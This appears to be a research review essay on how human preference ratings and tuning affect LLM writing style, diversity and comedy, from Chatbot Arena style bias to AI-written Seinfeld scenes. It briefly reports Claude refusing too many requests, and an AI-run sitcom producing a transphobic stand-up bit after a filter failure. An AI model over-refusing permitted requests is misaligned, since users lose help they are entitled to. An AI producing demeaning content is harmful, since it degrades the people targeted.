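Visitors to Chatbot Arena send a prompt, read answers from two chatbots and vote for the better one. LMSYS, the organisation that started the site, turns these votes into a ranking with the Bradley-Terry model. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) explains how it added style to the formula:

P(A beats B) = σ(s(A) − s(B) + γ₁z₁ + γ₂z₂ + γ₃z₃ + γ₄z₄)

Here s is a chatbot's strength, and the four z terms are the normalised differences between the two answers in length, headings, bold text and lists. Each γ measures how strongly one of these features is associated with winning votes. Fitting the s and γ values together gives a strength for each chatbot that excludes the measured effect of style.

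Length had the largest coefficient, at 0.249, while the other three were between 0.019 and 0.031. If two chatbots are equally strong but one's answers are one unit of normalised length longer, that chatbot should win about 56% of the votes. This edge is modest, but it is enough to move chatbots that are close together in the ranking. After controlling for style, GPT-4o-mini fell from 6th place to 11th and Grok-2-mini from 6th to 18th, while Claude 3 Opus rose from 16th to 10th. The top two chatbots kept their places.

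Factors other than style also influenced these votes. Interconnects' *GPT-4o-mini changed ChatBotArena*, a newsletter article based on reading some of them, points to GPT-4o-mini's lists and line breaks, but also to Claude refusing too many requests. LMSYS warns that a long answer may win because it contains worked reasoning, and its method cannot separate that effect from the effect of length alone. A clear layout can also be a good reason to prefer an answer. LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* later extended the method to emoji and emotional tone, though this analysis is also observational.

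In April 2025, a dispute arose over a chatbot that Meta had customised for the site. In its announcement of Llama 4 Maverick, Meta had advertised a score of 1417 for an "experimental chat version". LMArena, the site's operator by then, later said that Meta should have been clearer that this was "a customized model to optimize for human preference" (both quoted in Willison, 2025). LMArena released more than 2,000 of the comparisons, and The Decoder (2025) reported that the customised model's answers were consistently longer and more formatted, with frequent emoticons. The version that Meta had released to the public ranked below several older models, including GPT-4o, when LMArena tested it.

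heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* points out in Meta's defence that the rules did not specifically forbid customised versions, and that the entry had "Experimental" in its name. The two versions may also have differed in more than style, so the drop doesn't measure what emoticons and formatting are worth.

### How well do corrections work?

The simplest correction is to balance the comparisons, so that the longer answer wins no more often than the shorter one. When Singhal and colleagues did this for general questions, the correlation between reward and length fell from 0.72 to −0.13, but the reward model's accuracy also fell, from 61.5% to 52.6%, hardly better than guessing. On conversations, balancing barely reduced the correlation. Data augmentation, which adds artificial comparisons, worked better, halving the correlation on general questions to 0.35 and raising accuracy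 slightly to 62.5%.

Changes to the reinforcement learning step gave mixed results. A direct penalty for length made training fail in two of the three settings. Rescaling the rewards cut the average answer to a general question from 230 tokens to 128, and the LLM judges rated the quality almost as high. But on conversations, answers from the model trained with rescaled rewards lost to those from ordinary RLHF 59% of the time.

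Specialized reward models had limited success on Liu and colleagues' benchmark. When the worse answer was more elaborate, OffsetBias, which was trained to resist such biases, picked the better one 50.2% of the time, about the same as guessing. Nemotron-340B, which scores correctness and verbosity separately, reached 56.1%. Its correctness score clearly separated better from worse answers on safety prompts, but not on mathematics or code. Improving the reward model still seems worthwhile. In a comparison of four reward models, those less influenced by style produced chatbots that depended less on style, although four is a very small sample.

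Another approach is to change what raters do. In Hosking and colleagues' first experiment, raters who checked for specific errors gave overall ratings that followed the errors more closely than those of raters without a checklist. A checklist is easy to add, but it didn't make raters reliable, since crowdworkers with the same kind of checklist missed most of the factual errors in assertive answers. Hosking and colleagues suggest using trained and well-motivated raters. That may help, but Wen's evaluators had relevant experience and bonuses for being right and still did badly within their time limits, so experts probably need enough time to use their expertise.

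### Why comedy may be especially exposed

None of these experiments asked people to judge comedy, so applying their results to jokes is an inference. A rater can see at a glance that an answer has characters' names, stage directions and short lines of banter. To tell whether its jokes work, she has to read each set-up and punchline and notice whether the punchline gives the set-up a second meaning that makes sense.

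Raters may not have time to read carefully. Hosking and colleagues paid crowdworkers 30 pence for each pair of texts they rated for overall quality, and median pay came to more than £13 an hour, which implies less than a minute and a half per pair. At a typical reading speed of about 240 words a minute, reading two 300-word scenes takes two and a half minutes. A contractor who has to rank nine scenes has even more reason to skim.

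A reward model may have similar trouble. "A gummy grizzly" differs from the working punchline by only one word, as the false sentence about the cat does from the true one. The reward model in that example scored the false sentence only 0.01 lower. If it penalized the failed joke as little, a few extra lines of lively banter could easily make up the difference.

A rater doesn't need to look anything up to know whether a joke made her laugh, so raters who read closely may be better at judging jokes than at catching factual errors. If so, most bad ratings of comedy would come from skimming, and preference training should work better on one-line jokes than on whole scenes, which are easier to skim. A checklist that asked raters to identify each joke's incongruity and resolution could also help.

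## Does preference training make writing more human or more uniform?

If raters choose partly on how an answer looks, preference training should measurably change a model's prose. Most researchers who study this compare a base model with its "instruct" version, and both with human writing. But an instruct model has normally gone through SFT as well as preference training, so a difference between the two versions doesn't show which stage caused it.

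### Continuing a text in the same style

Milička, Marklová and Cvrček (2025), in *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts*, gave models the first 500 words of British English texts and compared the models' continuations with the original ones. They scored style with the linguist Douglas Biber's method, which counts 67 features of grammar and vocabulary and groups those that tend to occur together into six scales. Past-tense verbs and third-person pronouns, for example, both raise a text's score for narrative.

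The base version of Llama 3.1 405B came closest to the human writers. On average, its continuations differed from theirs about as much as the two halves of a human text differ from each other. OpenAI's davinci-002, an older base model, also did very well. Most models wrote in a more informational and less conversational style than the human writers, and spelled out what they were referring to where the humans relied on the situation to make it clear. Milička and colleagues note that *Do LLMs write like humans?* (Reinhart, Markey and colleagues, 2025), a study of grammatical and rhetorical style, had reached a similar result about base models.

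Tuning may also exaggerate the features of a genre. Milička and colleagues compared the chat version of GPT-3.5-turbo with a version that continues text. The two versions wrote similar news and academic prose, but the chat version's fiction, including humour, was even further from informational prose than fiction normally is. That would fit a model that overdoes the recognisable features of comic writing. The comparison doesn't test the effect of RLHF, though, because both versions had gone through it.

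Some of the gap between base and tuned models may come from the prompts. The base models needed no instructions, but the tuned models tended to summarise the text or answer questions in it, so the researchers had to tell them to continue in the same style. The choice of instructions mattered, since ChatGPT's own long system prompt changed GPT-3.5-turbo's style a lot.

### How predictable is the next sentence?

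A sentence can have perfectly human grammar and still be easy to see coming. Surprisal measures how unexpected a word is to a language model:

surprisal = −log p(word | text so far)

A word with a probability of 1 in 2 has a surprisal of 0.69, and one with a probability of 1 in 1,000 has a surprisal of 6.9. Surprisal depends on the model as well as the text.

Sui (2026), in *LLMs Exhibit Significantly Lower Uncertainty in Creative Writing Than Professional Writers*, tested 28 models on two collections of short stories, one from the *New Yorker* and one from workshops for skilled writers. At each sentence, a model read the story so far and wrote a continuation as long as the author's next sentence. The same model was then used to measure the surprisal of both versions. On the *New Yorker* stories, the authors' sentences were typically 2.1 to 2.3 times as surprising as the base models' continuations,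 and 2.1 to 3.9 times as surprising as the instruct models'. Tuning raised the ratio from 2.2 to 3.9 for Gemma 3 4B but hardly changed it for Llama 3.1 8B or Mistral Small. By this measure, the base models wrote far more predictably than professionals, and tuning usually widened the gap.

The measure favours the model's own text, however, because a model mostly picks words that it rates as probable. Tuning could also raise the ratio by making a model worse at predicting human fiction, without making its own writing any more predictable. Sui therefore gives more weight to a second measure, pointwise mutual information:

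PMI = log P(sentence | story so far) − log P(sentence)

A sentence has a high PMI when the preceding text makes it much more likely than it would be on its own. Every model's continuations had a higher PMI than the human authors' sentences, and the gap was wider for creative writing than for essays or news. Tuning made less difference here. Among the 11 models that Sui tested on the *New Yorker* stories in both base and instruct versions, the gap widened for seven, narrowed for three and stayed the same for one. These results are good evidence that models rely on the preceding text more than professional writers do, but much weaker evidence that tuning is the reason.

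Less predictable writing isn't necessarily better, either. Sui found that continuations with higher surprisal got slightly higher quality scores, but the average correlations were only 0.07 for human text and 0.11 for the models' text. The scores also came from another model, trained on experts' preferences. Mayerhofer and Schacht's nonsensical endings showed that surprise alone isn't enough for a joke. A punchline has to be hard to predict and still depend on the set-up, and neither surprisal nor PMI alone measures both.

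### Two generations of models on the news

Gude, Santos-Ríos and colleagues (2026), in *More Aligned, Less Diverse?*, compared the opening paragraphs of *New York Times* articles with paragraphs that models wrote from the same headlines and first three words. They used a computer grammar of English to identify the constructions and types of word in each sentence, and measured variety with the Shannon index:

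H = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the share of construction i among all constructions in the text, so H is the average surprisal of a construction. H is high when a writer uses many constructions fairly evenly.

The newspaper's own prose barely changed between 2023 and 2025. The newer models used less varied grammar and types of word than the older ones. The drop was greater for types of word, which the older models had varied more than the journalists did. The newer models also tended to avoid names, dates and measurements, and their sentences were longer but simpler to analyse. Only 1% to 4% of their sentences had 15 tokens or fewer, compared with 35% to 39% of the older models' and about a third of the journalists'. If this pattern carried over to comic dialogue, it would leave little room for short replies and punchlines.

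All the older models in this study were base models and all the newer ones were instruct models, but the two groups also differed in training data and prompt. Gude and colleagues told the newer models to act as professional journalists and write a paragraph of several sentences. The newer models wrote more uniform news under these conditions, but it is unclear how much of the change came from tuning, let alone from preference training.

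### Elias, the lighthouse keeper

The clearest case of uniform storytelling comes from *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?* (Hamilton and Mimno, 2026). Hamilton and Mimno asked four models for a story 5,000 times each, using five bare requests such as "Write a story". The models were Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, GPT-5.4-Mini and a 7-billion-parameter version of OLMo 3, whose developer, the Allen Institute for AI, publishes its training data. They chose small models to save money, but report that larger models from the same families write similar stories.

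To find what the 20,000 stories shared, they used another model to pick out the characters' first names, the settings and the professions. They kept words that at least half of the models had used, then applied a statistical cut-off to select the most common, which left 11: Elias, Mara, Elara, lighthouse, keeper, clockmaker, baker, fisherman, librarian, mayor and conductor. At least one of these words appeared in 88.3% of the stories. "Lighthouse" appeared in 51.2% and "Elias" in 26.5%. Claude titled 56% of its stories "The Lighthouse Keeper's Secret".

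All four models wrote about lighthouses, but their character names differed. Gemini used Elias far more than the others did, GPT-5.4-Mini tended to use Mara, and OLMo tended to use Elara.

The simplest explanation would be that these words are common in what the models learned from. Hamilton and Mimno checked this against 2,700 contemporary novels and OLMo 3's training data, including its post-training data, which covers everything after pretraining. The table gives occurrences per million words:

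| Word | The four models' stories | Published novels | Fiction in pretraining data | Fiction in post-training data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elias | 2,428 | 2.7 | 4.0 | 52.7 |
| Elara | 1,221 | 0.0 | 1.2 | 108 |
| keeper | 1,495 | 7.2 | 14.7 | 10.0 |
| lighthouse | 3,005 | 5.5 | 4.6 | 10.1 |

Even in the post-training fiction, "Elias" is about 46 times rarer than in the generated stories, and "lighthouse" is about 300 times rarer. Only 3.8% of OLMo 3's 78,958 post-training stories contain any of the 11 words. (The paper gives a total of 3,053 such stories, but its counts by stage add up to 3,010.) Many of the other stories are fan fiction about cartoons and video games, and some contain adult content or toilet humour. A model that reproduced this mixture would rarely write about a lighthouse keeper.

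The 11 words are more common in the data used for later stages of training. They appear in 3.0% of the 68,674 stories used for SFT, 8.0% of the 6,876 used for DPO and 10.9% of the 3,408 used for reinforcement learning. This fits the idea that a small amount of data in the later stages had a large effect, but doesn't prove it. For DPO, Hamilton and Mimno counted only the preferred answer in each pair. If the rejected stories used the words just as often, training on the pairs would do little to make the model use them more.

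Hamilton and Mimno don't settle on a cause, but they speculate that developers train models to avoid copyrighted characters and adult content, which would make the gentle, generic stories the safest choice. The vague requests may also matter. People who want fan fiction normally name the characters, so the most relevant training examples could be the few that answered equally vague requests. However, Hamilton and Mimno saw similar behaviour with more complex prompts. Typicality bias doesn't obviously explain the result, because raters who prefer familiar text should favour common names, and "Elara" is very rare in the pretraining fiction.

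### Which stage narrows the range?

OLMo 3's developer also publishes copies of the model from each stage of training, so researchers can test the stages separately. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, had 7-billion-parameter versions answer each prompt 16 times and measured how much the answers differed in meaning. They did this by converting each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning and averaging the distances between the lists. The table shows the results over 15 tasks, as percentages of the base model's diversity:

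| Version of OLMo 3 | Change at SFT | Change at DPO | Change at reinforcement learning | Diversity left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think, which reasons before it answers | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38 |
| Instruct, which answers directly | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34 |
| RL-Zero, without SFT or DPO | none | none | −7 | 93 |

In the Think version, nearly all of the diversity loss happened during SFT, before any preference training. This is a serious problem for the view that models become uniform because they learn from comparisons. In the Instruct version, DPO caused more of the loss, possibly because the model had more diversity left to lose.

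These stages are hard to separate. The Think version's SFT examples came from two other AI models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1. If preference training had already narrowed those models' answers, SFT on them would narrow the Think version's answers too. The Instruct version's SFT began from the Think version's SFT model rather than the base model, so most of the diversity was already gone when it started, and it recovered some. The reinforcement learning stage rewarded answers that a program can check, and GPT models judged some of the DPO pairs. OLMo 3 is therefore a good test of when a modern open model loses diversity, but not of RLHF with human raters.

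The best-known comparison is *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity* (Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues, 2024). According to Skobelev and colleagues, it found that RLHF made summaries less varied, both among answers to one prompt and between answers to different prompts, but made no meaningful difference to the variety of answers to general instructions. Karouzos and colleagues also cite a 2025 study in which diversity in storytelling fell most during DPO. These results suggest that preference training often reduces diversity, but that SFT can reduce it as much or more, depending on the data.

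Karouzos and colleagues found that tuning could make a model's stories less varied even as an AI judge preferred them individually. 16 stories from the base model amounted to about 6.9 different ones, by a measure that counts near-duplicates together. For both Think and Instruct, this fell to about 2.6. Yet when GPT-4.1-mini compared individual stories, it preferred those from Think and Instruct to the base model's more than 97% of the time. RL-Zero kept the base model's variety, but its stories won only about half of their comparisons.

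By contrast, the wording of the stories became more varied. A measure of varied phrasing rose from 0.23 for the base model to 0.80 for Think, while diversity of meaning fell from 0.54 to 0.20. Somebody who asked Think for several comic scenes might get the same idea in different words each time. Some variety of meaning remained, since in another test the tuned models' stories still contradicted one another in their details.

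### When tuning does the opposite

Tuned models are not always too uniform. Skobelev and colleagues compared programs written by four instruct models with human solutions to the same problems. The two Qwen models' programs were more varied than people's, and the two Gemma models' were less varied. After further SFT on human solutions, all four moved closer to the human level of variety. The same models also answered opinion surveys, where three repeated themselves 1.6 to 2.9 times as often as real respondents. After training on more than about 3,000 human answers, each model's typical repetition rate came within 10% of the human rate. These results suggest that fine-tuning doesn't have to make models uniform, though both experiments measured variety rather than quality, and neither involved stories or jokes.

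Tuning can also remove a mannerism that people associate with AI. In *The Last Fingerprint* (Freeburg, 2026), the base version of Llama 3.1 8B used four em dashes in 8,186 words of essays, while the tuned version used none in 9,241 words. The tuned version also used fewer headings, lists and other formatting (5 instances against 28). The evidence on dashes is weak, because even if both versions used them at the same rate, all four would appear in the base model's essays about 5% of the time by chance, and more often if dashes come in clusters.

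A comparison across developers also suggests that tuning can make a writing habit more or less common. Freeburg counted 10.6 em dashes per 1,000 words for OpenAI's GPT-4.1, 1.4 for its later GPT-5.4 and none for two tuned Llama models. Even GPT-4.1 was within the range of eight published human essays, which had between 0.3 and 17.1. These models differ in much more than their preference training, but developers can evidently reduce a model's use of em dashes if they want to.

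### What uniformity does to comedy, and what helps

A person who asks for one joke may never notice that the model tells everybody the same one. The repetition becomes a problem at the second request, because a joke that depends on surprise works much less well once the listener knows the ending. The survey of pun generation found that models repeat themselves in wordplay too. Uniformity also weakens best-of-N sampling, because a comedy writer who asks for 16 scenes and gets two or three ideas in different words has little to choose from.

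More variety wouldn't necessarily make a model funnier, though, since it could tell a different dull joke every time.

As a simple remedy, Zhang and colleagues, who proposed typicality bias, suggest asking the model for several answers at once, with a probability for each, and picking one at random according to those probabilities. A model that produces "Elara" whenever it is asked for one name has to produce other names when it is asked for five.

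*Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (Mozo Quesada, Gálvez Rojas and López Valverde, 2026) tested this idea on characters' names, with 20 models and 44,782 stories in four languages. A model first wrote a story with placeholders for the names. It then proposed five sets of names with probabilities, and a program drew one set and filled it in. On average, this cut by 89% the chance that two characters picked at random from a model's stories shared a name. When the researchers kept the placeholders but simply asked for names to fill them, "Elara" was still the most common name for 8 of 19 models.

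The method keeps no record of earlier outputs, so a model could propose the same five names, or the same five jokes, every time. To prevent this, Mozo Quesada and colleagues counted the names already used and rejected sets that contained common ones. This reduced the average chance of a shared name from 7.3% to 0.4%, but used 3.3 times as many tokens as the baseline.

Telling the models what to avoid worked less well. A general instruction to avoid clichéd names made no significant difference. Telling each model to avoid its 20 most-used names got rid of those names, but the models then overused new ones, such as "Hemlock" and "Fitzwilliam". In English stories, the share of characters whose first names appear in official US records fell from 52% to 20%. Llama 3.3 70B, which had rarely named its characters before, began calling them "Zorvath" and "Zephyrine".

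Karouzos and colleagues conclude that developers cannot restore diversity only by changing what happens when the model writes. But the change they tested, stopping the Think model from reasoning before it answered, is quite different from asking for several options. The results on names show that a model can still produce more variety than it does by default, at least for a detail as easy to swap as a name.

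Swapping names doesn't make the story more original. Three readers, one of them an author of the study, compared pairs of stories without knowing which method had produced each one. In comparisons with ordinary stories, they preferred the full method's names in six of the eight that had a clear winner, but judged the ordinary story more creative in seven of ten. Both samples are too small to rule out chance. A joke is also harder to vary than a name because a new punchline has to fit the set-up, and a varied set of jokes may still contain no funny ones.

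## Why can a generated sitcom scene have the form of comedy without its logic?

The bubble sort scene lacked a punchline, and nothing about Jerry's character made it funny that he had to learn an algorithm. Somebody replied to goodside that George, not Jerry, would be the one to take a computing class. George is vain and lies constantly, so a class could go wrong for him in ways that follow from his character.

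ChatGPT could handle the topic and imitate a voice. In another answer that goodside posted, it explained how slow bubble sort can be, with code examples, in the style of a wise guy from a 1940s gangster film. But a comic scene about bubble sort takes more than that, because the sorting should cause the trouble.

### What generated scripts copy

The real *Seinfeld* scripts in the public collection *seinfeld scripts* put the speaker's name before each speech, add gestures and tones of voice in brackets, and name the place when the scene changes. The speeches are short, and characters often answer a question with another question. Generated scripts usually have these features too, along with cues for audience laughter if the prompt asks for them.

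Generated scenes may also contain small jokes. In one *Seinfeld* script by GPT-4, Elaine teaches her friends two programming languages. When she mentions pointers, which store memory addresses, Kramer thinks of the laser pointers he uses to tease cats. When she gets to inheritance, a way of building one piece of code on another, George asks about inheriting money. Both jokes rely on a word with two meanings, so the script has some comic logic. But Elaine corrects each misunderstanding at once and carries on with the lesson. Nobody acts on a mistake, and the two jokes could swap places without affecting anything else.

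### What a sitcom scene needs

In most sitcom scenes, somebody wants something and can't easily get it. In one of the real scripts, George wants free advice about his arm from Wendy, a physical therapist he has just met. This embarrasses Elaine, who slaps him on the arm once Wendy has gone. In *The Chinese Restaurant*, a 1991 episode, George, Elaine and Jerry spend the whole time waiting for a table. They would just be chatting in a queue if they didn't each have an aim. George is trying to phone his girlfriend, Elaine is desperately hungry, and Jerry has lied to get out of dinner with his uncle. The head waiter thwarts all three.

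The trouble then has to get worse, often because a character tries to fix it. Elaine's quick corrections badly weaken the GPT-4 script because a misunderstanding that lasts only one line has no time to escalate.

The ending should also use something the audience already knows. A callback uses a detail from much earlier, which people have usually stopped thinking about. In a *Seinfeld* speech, George describes saving a whale by pulling an object out of its blowhole, and then produces a golf ball. The ball belongs to Kramer, who has been hitting golf balls in a separate storyline. It explains what was wrong with the whale and joins the two stories.

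### A quarrel caused by bubble sort

Bubble sort goes along a list and compares each item with its neighbour. If the two are in the wrong order, it swaps them. One trip along the list is called a pass, and the algorithm keeps making passes until there is nothing left to swap.

Suppose Jerry has an exam on this in the morning. He is at a wedding where the photographer wants the guests in order of height, so he offers to practise on them. George is standing between his girlfriend, Carol, and her ex-husband, Dennis.

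"I only compare people who are next to each other," Jerry says. "If the one on the left is taller, they swap. When I reach the end of the row, that's one pass. You and Dennis are the same height, so you stay put."

"The same height?" says George. "I've got two inches on him!"

"Fine. Then you swap."

George steps proudly to the right, which leaves Dennis next to Carol. Dennis puts an arm round her.

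"All right, he's taller! Swap us back!"

"I can't. You'll have to wait for the next pass."

"He's *making* the next pass!"

It may not be a great joke, but it clearly depends on the details of the scene. George loses his place beside Carol because he boasts about his height, and the boast matters only because the algorithm swaps neighbours. There would be no quarrel if Jerry had been learning French verbs, and George would have no last line if Jerry had said "round" instead of "pass". The GPT-4 script depends much less on its details, since any technical term with an everyday meaning could replace "pointer". Changing the topic is therefore a useful way to test whether a scene's comedy depends on it, much as changing a word tests a pun.

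### Why form is easier to learn

Every script has speakers' names and stage directions, and a model can predict them from the last few lines. But a callback is specific to its script and depends on a detail that may be several pages back.

Pretraining trains a model to lower the surprisal of each token, and a rough calculation suggests that learning a script's layout helps with this far more than recognising a callback. Suppose that an episode has 300 speeches, and that knowing the layout lowers the total surprisal at the start of each one by 3 nats, or 900 over the episode. Recognising a callback might raise the probability of a single word from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10, which lowers surprisal by 4.6 nats. With these invented but plausible numbers, learning the layout lowers surprisal by nearly 200 times as much. Knowing the layout also helps the model predict the next script, while knowing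 about the golf ball doesn't.

Much simpler technology can pick up some of the form as well. The A.V. Club's *A bunch of comedy writers teamed up with a computer* describes a *Seinfeld* script written with predictive keyboards, which suggest the next word as a phone does. The writers gave each main character a separate keyboard, trained on that character's lines from the third season, and made others for the stage directions and the stand-up. The script has some of the show's rhythm and diction, but people chose among the suggestions, so the resemblance isn't due to the keyboards alone. Another weak generator produced a script without such help. Its names and brackets are in the right places, but Elaine complains that she "can't get a rubber favor".

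Next-token prediction rewards getting the joke, though only on a few words. A good punchline is hard to guess, but a model that has found the second meaning in the set-up will give the punchline a higher probability than a model that hasn't. Ajayi and Mitra's (2026) claim in *HumorGen* that next-token prediction "inherently conflicts" with the surprise and incongruity that comedy requires therefore seems too strong. The conflict arises mainly when a model writes, if it keeps choosing the most probable continuation. Their own results also count against the claim, because supervised fine-tuning, which uses the same objective, taught their 7-billion-parameter model to write better jokes than larger tuned models did.

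If this account is right, a model can learn the form of comedy better than its logic during pretraining, before any rater has seen its answers. RLHF could still widen this gap, because the model also learns recurring features more easily than logic from human feedback.

### Can a model prepare an ending?

Research on rhyme has shown that a language model can sometimes plan the end of a line in advance, even though it writes one token at a time. This casts doubt on the common explanation that its punchlines are weak because it cannot plan ahead.

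Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes experiments that traced the computations inside Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model. In one, the model had to complete a couplet whose first line ended with "grab it". TIME's *How This Tool Could Decode AI’s Inner Mysteries* reports that at the break between the two lines, words that rhyme with "grab it" were already active inside the model. It then wrote a second line ending in "rabbit".

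A rhyme in a model's output doesn't prove that the model planned it. *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (2025) contrasts planning with improvisation, in which the model writes the line token by token and chooses a rhyme only when it reaches the last word. The model counts as planning only if it represents the final word earlier in the line and that representation influences the words in between. The second condition is needed because a model could represent a rhyme word such as "rabbit" from the start but write the same line it would have written without it.

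Later studies disagree about how common such planning is. *What's the plan?* (2026) reports evidence of planning in 23 open-weight models with between 1 billion and 32 billion parameters. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) found something closer to improvisation. The models it examined began the second line with little planning, and features that mark the end of a line of verse became active only near the end of that line, where they directed the model back to the rhyme. Different models and methods may explain part of the disagreement. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) looks for positions in the text where a simple probe can read the coming rhyme from the model's internal state, and calls such a state "planning-compatible". The cautious term is sensible because a probe can find information that the model never uses.

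Even the strongest of these results falls far short of plotting a sitcom. The second line of a couplet is perhaps eight words long and must end on a sound the first line has already set, whereas nothing fixes the ending of a comic scene in advance. To prepare the wedding joke, a writer has to think of the two meanings of "pass", give George a rival, and have Jerry use the word innocently several lines before it matters.

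Human writers don't always plan that far ahead either. According to Australian Golf Digest, Jerry Seinfeld said on a talk show that the golf ball was "never in the script" until the night before they filmed George's speech, when he suggested it to his co-writer Larry David. They already had a whale in distress and Kramer's golf balls, and the joke came from noticing that a golf ball could explain the whale's distress.

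A language model could in principle do the same, because it can draw on everything earlier in the scene when it writes the last line. So a lack of planning can't fully explain why callbacks are rare. The model also has to recognise that two unrelated details fit together, and pretraining gives it little practice at that. Human writers can also go back and plant a detail that the ending turns out to need, while a model writing a scene straight through can't change earlier lines.

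Reasoning models remove that last obstacle. They write notes before they answer, so they can choose a punchline first, build a set-up for it and throw away a bad draft. They may not do this well for comedy, because their extra training can't easily reward a good joke. Reasoning first didn't make OLMo 3's stories more varied in Karouzos and colleagues' experiment, but a model could still use its notes to improve a joke.

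### "Nothing, Forever"

Two weeks after the bubble sort scene, a *Seinfeld* parody called *Nothing, Forever* began showing these weaknesses around the clock. Mismatch Media, an art collective led by Skyler Hartle and Brian Habersberger, started streaming it on Twitch on 14 December 2022. Four blocky figures called Larry, Fred, Yvonne and Kakler talked in an apartment, and Larry also performed stand-up. OpenAI's GPT-3 Davinci wrote the dialogue, Microsoft's speech software read it aloud, and a video game engine drew the pictures. The Davinci version was most likely text-davinci-003, which OpenAI had tuned with RLHF.

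In 404 Media's *‘This…Is Horrible’*, Habersberger explains that the team defined the characters' personalities and, to some extent, their relationships, but had little say over the events in their lives, so the model largely determined the plot. Digital Trends describes a typical scene, in which Yvonne has a new cat named Mr. Pickles and Fred finds the name odd. Larry asks whether she will feed the cat pickles. She says she will give it cat food, with a slice of pickle as an occasional treat, and Fred wonders whether this will lead to cravings for things like pickle and mustard sandwiches. Then the laugh track plays, followed by music. The lines are connected only because they all concern pickles. None of the characters wants anything, and the conversation could end at any point.

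Laughter also came after lines that weren't jokes. Pirate Wires' *The AI-Generated, Never-Ending Seinfeld Twitch Stream, Explained* transcribes an exchange in which Fred asks whether there is anything after death. Larry gives a long, sincere answer about how precious life is and asks for Fred's thoughts, and the audience laughs. The team used recorded laughter and put each scene together with its own software, which it called the "director". The bad timing may have come from that software rather than from GPT-3, so the exchange is weaker evidence about the language model than it looks.

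Some of the stand-up contained real jokes, but Larry kept repeating them. One was "What did the fish say when it hit the wall? Dam!" The pun works because a dam is a wall that a fish might swim into. But the joke is old, so the model could reproduce it without finding the double meaning. ChatGPT also repeated jokes. Jentzsch and Kersting (2023), in *ChatGPT is fun, but it is not funny!*, had it generate 1,008 jokes, and more than 90% of them were repeats of the same 25.

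The show's first run ended when Twitch suspended the channel for 14 days. On 5 February 2023, Larry had told his audience that he was thinking of doing a routine about how being transgender is a mental illness, complained that nobody was laughing, and asked where everybody had gone. In a statement quoted in Vice's *AI-Generated ‘Seinfeld’ Show Banned on Twitch After Transphobic Standup Bit*, the show's staff blamed an outage of OpenAI's Davinci model, which had led them to switch to another OpenAI model, Curie. OpenAI's moderation tools had worked with Davinci but failed to block Curie's output.

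The switch to Curie doesn't isolate the effect of RLHF. Curie probably hadn't had the same preference training, but as *AI generated sitcom Nothing, Forever booted from Twitch* notes, it was also a smaller model, and the filtering failed at the same time. The incident concerned which subjects the model would joke about, and nobody measured which model was funnier.

### Who was being funny?

Many people found *Nothing, Forever* hilarious, and at its peak more than 10,000 were watching at once. Reason's *Nothing, Forever Is Funny, but Not the Way Seinfeld Is Funny* describes Larry standing on stage for minutes without a word, and concludes that the reasons for laughing were entirely different from those for laughing at *Seinfeld*. The Escapist's *Nothing Forever is an infinite AI-generated Seinfeld episode* calls the dialogue fairly nonsensical but says the randomness made it really funny.

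Incongruity and resolution can explain this. Laughter after a sincere speech about death breaks the viewer's expectation, and the viewer resolves the incongruity by remembering that a machine is producing the show. The joke is complete, but its resolution comes from the viewer rather than the script. With well-timed laughter, the same line would lose most of its appeal. A human comedian might write such a scene on purpose, as a parody of sitcoms, but nothing suggests that GPT-3 did.

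Viewers added a lot of the comedy. They filled the chat with fish symbols whenever the fish joke recurred and greeted Larry in unison at the start of his routines. Habersberger told 404 Media that they even wrote encyclopedia articles about a character's former wives and jobs. An audience like that turns repeated jokes into catchphrases and continuity errors into new facts about a character's past.

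The show came back in March 2023 with new characters who no longer resembled the cast of *Seinfeld*, and fans hated it. Later that year it had about 30 to 70 viewers at a time. This fits the idea that much of the humour came from the contrast with a famous show, since the new version still had generated scripts and plenty of mistakes. But the novelty had also worn off, and a month off the air probably lost it viewers too.

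### Longer comic scripts since then

By 2024, a tuned model could write an exchange with a proper joke in it. In a *Seinfeld* scene by Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, George suspects that his girlfriend is an AI because she is perfect. Jerry suggests that she may simply like him, and George answers that no human woman would put up with him for this long. George's evidence about her is his opinion of himself, and the line would not suit Jerry. The same model was less successful in a scene about a restaurant where the chef decides what everybody eats. The first laughter cue in that scene comes after Jerry repeats, as a question, what Elaine has just told him. Both scenes were hand-picked, but the first shows that a tuned model can sometimes get the logic right over a few lines.

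Studies of longer comedy have mostly looked at other genres. *Can Language Models Make Fun?* (2022) used Chinese crosstalk, a traditional form of comic dialogue. Models received the first ten lines of a real script and wrote the next ten, and people rated the results. The best method reached about 65% of the general quality of the original scripts, but the models only had to continue a set-up that human writers had supplied. *A Confederacy of Models* (2023) compared 12 models by having raters score stories on several qualities. Humour was clearly the hardest for the models, and even the human writers scored lower on it than on most other qualities. Each model had only ten humour ratings, and all of these systems are now very old.

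More recent projects divide the work among several AI agents. *OpenMic* (2026) generates stand-up scripts and has a language model score them in the role of a senior producer. The score is weighted 30% for distinctive voices, 25% for the density and structure of set-ups and punchlines, 20% for how performers react to each other, 15% for coherence and callbacks, and 10% for overall shape. A script could score zero for its set-ups and punchlines and still earn 75% of the maximum. Even the set-up and punchline score depends partly on the number of punchlines, which a judge can count without finding any of them funny. A script can therefore score highly with good form and poor logic.

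*COMIC* (2026) makes short sketch comedy videos by a method closer to a writers' room. It keeps several separate groups of scripts, has the scripts in each group compete, and rewrites the losers using feedback drawn from the winners. AI critics, selected to match how real viewers engage with videos, judge the scripts. Rewriting lets a later draft plant a detail that an earlier one lacked, which addresses the problem of writing straight through. In tests with people and with separate AI critics, the system scored higher than other AI systems. The result is encouraging for repeated rewriting, but other generated comedy is a low standard to beat, and a rating of a finished video also reflects its pictures and performances.

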